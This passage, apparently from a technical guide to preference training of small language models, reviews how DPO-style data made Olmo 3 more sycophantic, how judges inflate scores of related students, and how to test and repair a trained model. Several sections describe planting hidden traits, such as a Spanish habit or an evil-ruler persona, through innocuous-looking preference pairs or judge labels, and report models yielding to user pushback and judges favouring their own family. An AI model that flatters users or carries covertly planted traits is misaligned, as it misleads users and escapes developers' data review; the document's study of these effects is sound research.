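Other preference-training methods cause the same problem. The researchers trained the same student with KTO, both versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO, and all of them produced rates between 32% and 45%, at least as high as DPO's. The highest figure, for APO-down, is unreliable because almost half of that student's replies to the objections contained no readable choice. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to 21%, less than half the increase DPO caused, which suggests that most of DPO's effect comes from the contrast with the rejected answers.

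Filtering out 60,000 suspect pairs, of about 260,000, had little effect. The filter compared the student's internal activations on the test conversations before and after DPO, which gave a direction for the change in behaviour. It then removed the pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed most in that direction. In earlier work on another unwanted behaviour, removing 30,000 pairs this way had reduced that behaviour by 63%.

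The reason seems to be that the signal is spread thinly over nearly all the size-based pairs. When the student was trained on random samples of them, its rate was 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 31% with 75,000, which is about the level of the full dataset. A small sample barely shows the effect, but a developer would have to discard most of the data to get rid of it.

Judged pairs from many models lowered the effect. Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model, whose pairs were all judged, gave in slightly less often after DPO (7.0%) than before (11.4%). When the researchers kept its prompts but took the answers from the two Qwen3 models, the rate rose to 27.0%. A mixed pool of models makes it less likely that all the chosen answers come from one very sycophantic model. Sycophancy can still increase, because capable models win more comparisons and often give in more too. This may be why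 Olmo 3's judged pairs still raised the rate.

The researchers recommend choosing generators with similar rates of sycophancy. A developer can compare these rates before training by running the two-turn test on each candidate. The evidence covers only students of 7 and 8 billion parameters from the OLMo and Tülu families, and only one kind of sycophancy. It is unknown whether a 1-billion-parameter student would be affected more or less than these.

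### A smaller effect on other tests

The increase also depends on how the user objects. DPO made Olmo 3 7B give in more often to vaguer objections, but not to six further objections that named a particular wrong option, such as "Are you sure? Isn't the answer B". The model already gave in to those 97.5% of the time after SFT, and the rate was 96.7% after DPO.

This may explain why Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using the same Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints. They added SmolLM3 and measured how often each model gave in to rebuttals, agreed with users' opinions, and validated users who asked for personal advice. The table shows these rates before and after each model's preference stage.

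| Model | Gives in to rebuttals | Agrees with opinions | Validates the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The first test is the closest to the Stanford one, but its rebuttals escalate to detailed justifications and citations. Olmo 3 7B already gave in to most of these after SFT, so DPO had less room to make it worse. SmolLM3 didn't get worse on any test, although its reasoning pairs came from the same two Qwen3 models as Olmo 3's size-based pairs.

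Yang and colleagues also measured how closely the training data matched a direction in the models' activations that corresponds to sycophancy. SFT and preference examples matched it to a similar degree on average, but there were 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, so the researchers attribute most of the sycophancy to earlier stages. However, a DPO student learns from the difference between two answers, so an average over the examples is the wrong measure for DPO. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers matched the direction more closely than the rejected ones.

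### Hidden traits and log-linearity

The argument about C and R covers answers to the training prompts. It doesn't explain why the lesson should carry over to arguments about MMLU questions, which the training data doesn't contain. A possible explanation comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. They start from an approximation that holds fairly well in existing language models:

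log P(answer | instruction, prompt) ≈ f(instruction) · g(prompt, answer)

Here f and g turn text into vectors of roughly 10,000 numbers. Adding a standing instruction, such as "always reply in Spanish", changes f by a fixed vector v, so it changes the log-probability of every answer to every prompt by v · g. Even a pair of English answers about gardening will align slightly with the Spanish direction, either positively or negatively.

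A trait too faint to notice when reading pairs one at a time can still have a large effect on the student, because small moves in the same direction add up while random moves mostly cancel. Suppose each pair moves the student by 0.01 in the direction of the trait and by 1 in some random direction. After 100 pairs, the trait has contributed 1 and the random moves about 10. After 100,000 pairs, the trait has contributed 1,000 and the random moves only about 316.

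Aden-Ali and colleagues used preference data to plant traits in students deliberately. They gave a teacher an instruction and measured how much it increased the teacher's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. If the chosen answer's log-probability is 5.0 higher than the rejected one's without the instruction and 5.4 higher with it, the pair scores 0.4. They kept the highest-scoring pairs and trained students on them without giving the students the instruction. A student trained on pairs containing no Spanish began to reply in Spanish. The same method made students favour a particular animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler.

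The traits also passed to students from other model families. In their lecture notes on the work, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) explain this by assuming that different models share roughly the same g, and that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's position relative to it. If so, two generators with different positions would differ in a consistent way on every prompt, including prompts about disputed MMLU answers. This would account for the Stanford result, but nobody has tested it directly.

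The two effects have different causes. In the log-linear experiments, someone selects pairs with a trait in mind, and the models that wrote the answers need not have that trait. Nobody selected for sycophancy in Olmo 3's data, where it probably comes from the contrast between the two models that generated the answers. The Stanford-led researchers tried the selection method on the size-based pairs, using an instruction to yield to social pressure. With Olmo 3's training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made the student no more sycophantic than 25,000 random ones. The method worked on an older preference dataset built from many sources. It may have failed on the size-based pairs because almost all of them carry the signal, leaving no especially sycophantic subset to select.

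*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a tool that may help developers find hidden traits without knowing what to look for. The tool searches for an instruction that would explain a dataset's effects. On preference pairs selected by the log-linear method, it recovered instructions that reflected the planted trait. It is an open question whether the tool would detect a trait spread through a whole dataset, as in Olmo 3's case.

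### A judge can pass on a trait too

When the student writes both answers in a pair, the pair no longer contrasts two models, but the judge can still introduce a trait through its choices. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B continue each list of numbers five times. A second copy of the model, told that it loved cats, acted as the judge. For each attempt, the researchers measured how much the instruction about cats raised the judge's probability of writing those numbers. They marked the attempt with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected.

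After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats in multiple-choice questions was 5.5 points higher than a control student's. When the labels were reversed, it was 7.9 points lower than the control's. The effect was weaker for pandas, and the main experiment used the judge's token probabilities rather than the written verdicts most teachers give. Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as carrying one bit per pair, but the judge also determined which two of the five attempts formed each pair, so it had more influence than a label alone would give it.

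### Labels that reward agreement

The most familiar explanation for sycophancy is that people like answers that agree with them, so the labels reward agreement and the student learns to agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that endorse it and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one can teach the reward model to favour either group.

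If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the labels, endorsing answers earn a higher average reward exactly when their log-odds of winning, averaged over all such comparisons, are positive. Winning most comparisons isn't enough. For example, if endorsing answers win 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% overall, but their average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09) because the tenth comparison is so lopsided.

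Optimisation then amplifies the preference. Suppose the reference model endorses the false belief 20% of the time, and any endorsing answer has a 60% chance of beating any correction. The reward for endorsing answers is then higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. By the formula for the best possible student, the endorsement rate rises to 27% with beta at 1 and to 94% with beta at 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues took a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that endorsed the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Under best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others.

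This explanation fails for Olmo 3. The Stanford-led team had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly each answer in the dataset endorsed the user's position. Chosen and rejected answers scored almost the same on average. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was chosen only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for true beliefs. The labels favoured correcting the user, yet the student became easier to talk out of correct answers.

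A developer can therefore check for agreement bias by reading or rating the pairs, but would miss a trait that comes from the generators. As a remedy for biased labels, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level. They haven't tested the penalty in training, and it depends on a reliable detector of agreement.

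*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* proposes adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in an irrelevant feature such as agreeableness. Each tie is labelled at random, so the feature stops predicting the winner. *Selective Tie Learning* shows that a tie has no effect if the student already gives both answers the same implicit reward, and that in theory the most useful ties tend to be those with the largest difference in implicit reward. But a developer needs to know which feature to vary to build ties, which is straightforward for flattery but much harder for a trait that no answer in the dataset displays.

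## Testing and repairing the trained student

A student that wins more comparisons after preference training may have become more useful, or it may only have learned what the grader rates highly. To find out which, a developer can start with inexpensive automatic comparisons and then have people read answers.

### Which models to compare

The finished student should be compared head to head with the same two models used in the small trial for deciding whether to add a preference stage. One is the SFT model it started from, and the other is a copy of that model with extra SFT on the chosen answers.

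The copy can be a weak baseline, though. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes a student that scored 76.0% on school mathematics problems before being trained on weak data in two ways. Its score fell to 46.4% with one method, apparently SFT, and rose to 81.5% with the other, apparently DPO. A student that had dropped to 60% would still beat a copy that scored 46.4%, so the student must also beat the original SFT model.

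A developer also needs separate tests for choosing settings and for reporting results. Curci and colleagues chose learning rates and values of beta using one group of tests, then evaluated their students on another.

### How a related judge inflates scores

Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates a student because the judge is related to the model that produced the student's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They used SFT to train a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the students' answers on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

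On AlpacaEval 2, the student trained on GPT-4o's answers beat the one trained on Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged, but in only 36.8% when Gemini judged. The leakage score compares each student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under the two judges. The GPT-4o student averages 45.95%, and its 55.1% under GPT-4o is 19.9% above that. The Gemini student averages 54.05%, and its 63.2% under Gemini is 16.9% above that. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the difference between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which is 18.3 percentage points here.

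The average score over both tests was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Leakage is therefore common but not universal. The score can't show which judge in a pair is biased, so three people also compared answers to 100 of the questions. Gemini favoured its own student the most relative to their verdicts, and Llama favoured its own the least.

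The next table shows how the score for GPT-4o and Gemini depended on the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relation | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

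The result in the second row complicates the use of public datasets. The judge's habits persisted through an intermediate model, so a dataset can be biased towards a judge that wrote none of it.

Preference training leaked much less than SFT. The score was 5.2% when the large models only judged pairs of answers and DPO trained the student on their verdicts. A teacher that writes the SFT data or the chosen answers may therefore pose the greater risk. But 5.2% still means a gap of about 5 points between the judges, which is as large as many of the gains researchers report for DPO.

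Small students showed somewhat more leakage in the SFT experiments. The leakage score was 26.8% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama student and 23.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Among Qwen 2.5 students, it was 31.1% at 0.5 billion parameters, 35.4% at 3 billion and 27.2% at 7 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that small students learn mostly features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting.

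Their rewriting experiment supports this. With a newer Gemini judge, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students was 17.5%. It fell to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when the rewrite removed their formatting. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

Warning the judge against favouritism didn't help. GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related student more often than it wrongly preferred the student's opponent, by 17.8 points without a warning and 18.3 with one. Correcting the verdicts using similar comparisons from a held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but a developer would have to collect those comparisons first.

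### Finding an unrelated judge

Judges also favour other models in their own family, even without any training link. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families judge answers to 194 prompts. The Qwen judge's support was 16 points higher for Qwen answers than for answers from the other families, while the Yi judge showed no such preference for its own family. But Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst, so these figures don't separate favouritism from quality.

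A fairer method keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a gain of 7.6 points from their own judge. Yi's answers gained the same amount, with 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. The gain was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

A developer can have both the teacher and an unrelated model compare the student with its SFT model. If the student's win rate is much higher with the teacher as judge than with the unrelated model, some of the apparent gain is probably leakage, although the two judges may also have different preferences.

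Llama judges look like a relatively safe choice. They had the smallest lift here and the least bias in the leakage experiments. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found that GPT and Claude judges overrated models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. But a judge with less favouritism isn't necessarily more accurate, and a Llama judge is a poor choice for a student trained on Llama's answers.

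A second judge helps most when it comes from a different model family. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that related models can agree because they share training data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), Qwen 2.5 72B judged facts correctly 66.5% of the time when a prompt contained a misleading appeal to authority. A check by another Qwen model raised this to 74.0%, but a check by a model from another family worked better on three of the four biases tested. *CoEval* (2026) takes its judges from several companies so that their preferences for models from their own families cancel out.

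Each comparison also needs to be run with the answers in both orders. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, swapping the answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts. Counting reversals as ties removes the order effect but, at that rate, leaves more than half of the comparisons without a preferred answer, so the developer will need more prompts to detect a small gain.

### Controlling for length

An unrelated judge may still prefer long answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this preference varies between model families, so a correction tuned for one judge may not work for another. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length. A developer using other prompts can make a rough adjustment by calculating the student's win rate separately for comparisons where its answer is longer and those where it is shorter, then averaging the two rates. This estimates how the student would do if it wrote the longer answer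 half of the time, but the prompts in the two groups may differ in other ways.

### Checkable tasks and abilities outside the pairs

Tasks with checkable answers can be scored without a judge. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes the tests for SmolLM3, which included competition mathematics, programming, graduate-level science and 541 prompts with precise instructions. The mathematics test had only 30 problems, so the developers averaged the results of 64 attempts at each. They also used altered versions of school mathematics problems to check whether the student had memorised the originals. Some of these tests would be too hard to show any change in students below 1 billion parameters, so easier ones would be more informative.

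Checking only final answers can miss a change in behaviour. SmolLM3's direct mode is supposed to answer without long reasoning. When the developers later trained that mode with reinforcement learning on mathematics, its scores rose, but an increase in answer length revealed that it had begun to write long chains of reasoning.

The remaining automatic tests should cover whatever the preference pairs left out:

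- Long inputs, such as finding and combining facts in a document much longer than any training pair.
- Factual honesty, with questions the student must answer in its own words. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made free answers less accurate but left multiple-choice scores unchanged.
- Refusals of both dangerous and harmless requests, since a student can become too compliant or too cautious.
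- Resistance to pushback, using the two-turn sycophancy test.

### Reading a sample

Reading a model's answers can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. While training SmolLM3, the developers asked an early version to talk like a pirate, and it didn't, because a bug had deleted the custom system instructions from every training example. Fixing the bug didn't change the benchmark scores, so the benchmarks could not have revealed it. An earlier SmolLM model answered greetings such as "How are you?" with equations, because its SFT data contained too much science.

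Readers are less useful for measuring small gains. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained readers agreed on 266 of 400 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 5 percentage points. It helps if readers don't know which model wrote which answer, and if they note specific faults, such as padding, false confidence or a missed instruction, as well as picking a winner.

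### What the training logs suggest

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* automatically records the reward margin, the reward accuracy and the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers. These metrics describe answers in the dataset, so to track KL divergence, answer length and repetition, the developer has to sample new answers from the student at each checkpoint.

| Sign | Likely fault | First remedy |
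|---|---|---|
| The margin grows while independently judged quality falls | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Reward accuracy nears 100% early, with no gain on other tests | A shortcut in the pairs | Look for features that predict the label, then rebuild the pairs |
| Reward accuracy stays near 50% | Noisy labels or too weak a push | Check a sample of labels, then try a higher learning rate |
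| The chosen log-probability falls sharply and new answers get worse | Harmful likelihood displacement | Remove the pairs with the most similar answers |
| KL divergence is much higher than in equally good runs | Too strong a push | Raise beta or lower the learning rate |
| Answers get much longer without getting more accurate | A length shortcut | Limit length differences in the pairs or correct for length in the loss |
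| Answers repeat themselves | Too little SFT or too strong a push | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then add an SFT term |

No single sign in the logs is enough to diagnose a failed run. Zephyr kept improving even though it ranked its training pairs almost perfectly, and chosen answers often become less likely in healthy runs. The advice on repetition has the weakest support. *DPOConfig*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, mentions reports that margins grew while answers got worse when the pairs were few or too similar, and that mixing SFT back in helped.

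### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a 1.5-billion-parameter student with DPO on a teacher's verdicts. The numbers in this example are invented. Reward accuracy reaches 98%, answers grow from 300 tokens to 480, and accuracy on 2,000 checkable questions drops from 60% to 58%. On 1,000 new prompts, the teacher prefers the student to its SFT model 66% of the time.

The win rate is 57% under an unrelated judge, so up to 9 points of the teacher's figure may be leakage. The student's answer is longer in 85% of these comparisons. It wins 60% of those and only 40% of the rest. Giving the two groups equal weight brings the win rate to 50%, with a standard error of about 2 points, so there is no sign of a gain apart from length.

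The drop on checkable questions could be chance, so the developer counts the answers that changed. The student got 180 questions wrong that the SFT model had got right, and 140 right that the SFT model had got wrong. The net loss is 40 questions, with a standard error of about √(180 + 140), or 18. The loss is more than two standard errors, so it is probably real. The length limit cut off only six of the newly wrong answers, so it doesn't explain the loss.

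The developer then tests the saved checkpoints. At the checkpoint 30% of the way through the run, answers were 15% longer than at the start, accuracy on the checkable questions was still 60%, and the length-balanced win rate was 54%. This checkpoint is the best model available without more training. The chosen answer is longer in 80% of the preference pairs, so the student would probably learn the same shortcut if trained on them again. The developer should limit the length differences before another run.

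### How Hugging Face repaired SmolLM3

SmolLM3 needed a different repair because most of the damage arose before its preference stage. The developers first tested several losses on preference pairs that taught precise instruction-following. APO-zero, the version of anchored preference optimization that raises the probability of chosen answers, raised the IFEval score 15 to 20 percentage points above the SFT model's. It also did best on tests unrelated to the pairs, so the developers used it in their remaining experiments.

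The model's scores fell on RULER, a test of long inputs. Hugging Face mainly blames the earlier reasoning stage, which used about 140 billion tokens. The preference examples can't have helped much, since they were capped at 24,000 tokens and the model was meant to handle up to 128,000.

To average the parameters, the developers first combined the preference-trained checkpoints into one model, called a soup. They then mixed it with the earlier checkpoint that still handled long inputs well:

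new parameter = 0.9 × soup's parameter + 0.1 × earlier parameter

If a parameter is 0.50 in the soup and 0.30 in the earlier checkpoint, it becomes 0.48. This can work because both models descend from the same pretrained model, so their parameters still correspond. Averaging two unrelated models would usually produce nonsense.

The merged model recovered the base model's RULER score at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens, and Hugging Face reports that it kept its performance on a wide range of other tasks. The announcement doesn't say how far the score had dropped, so it is hard to judge how much damage a merge like this can repair. The developers chose the 0.9 and 0.1 weights because they performed best for this model, and another student may need different ones.

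The RULER test was ready only a few days before the release. The developers later called it a mistake to start training before such tests were ready. With an earlier warning, they could have changed the reasoning data instead of repairing the finished model.

### Choosing a remedy by cost

| Remedy | Extra work | Most useful for | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Testing | Quality that rose and then fell | Damage from earlier stages, or shortcuts learned at once |
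| Weight merging | Averaging and testing a few mixtures | An ability that an earlier version still has | Faults that both versions share |
| Weaker push | Another training run | Too much movement from the reference model | Biased pairs |
| Rebuilt pairs | New answers or labels, then another run | Shortcuts, bad labels and inherited traits | Knowledge the student lacks |

Going back to an earlier checkpoint takes almost no work if the developer saved one. It would not have repaired SmolLM3, because the long-input problem began before the preference stage. Merging takes only a little more work, but mixing a student with its own SFT model also undoes some of the improvement from preference training, so the developer needs to run the full set of tests on each mixture.

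The SmolLM3 experiments give some guidance on making preference training gentler. Learning rates about ten times below the SFT rate improved both the reasoning and non-reasoning modes, while higher rates damaged the reasoning mode. The developers settled on 10^−6, a twentieth of the SFT rate. They tested beta values from 0.01 to 0.99 and got the best results at 0.1, while lower values left the model worse than it was after SFT. Their guide says a low beta keeps the student close to the reference model, but in these losses a low beta lets the student move further away. The poor results at low beta are better explained by the student moving too far.

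Using fewer preference pairs is another way to limit how much training changes the student. Results were fairly stable between 2,000 and 340,000 pairs, although results in reasoning mode got worse beyond 100,000. A developer can therefore test a repair on a small sample before paying for a full run.

Rebuilding the pairs usually takes the most work, particularly if a judge has to label them again. Capping length differences or dropping near-identical answers takes much less because it reuses existing labels. A developer should try these filters first, and generate new answers only if the fault comes from the generators, as sycophancy did in Olmo 3.

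Whichever repair the developer chooses, the repaired student needs a final test on prompts that played no part in choosing it.
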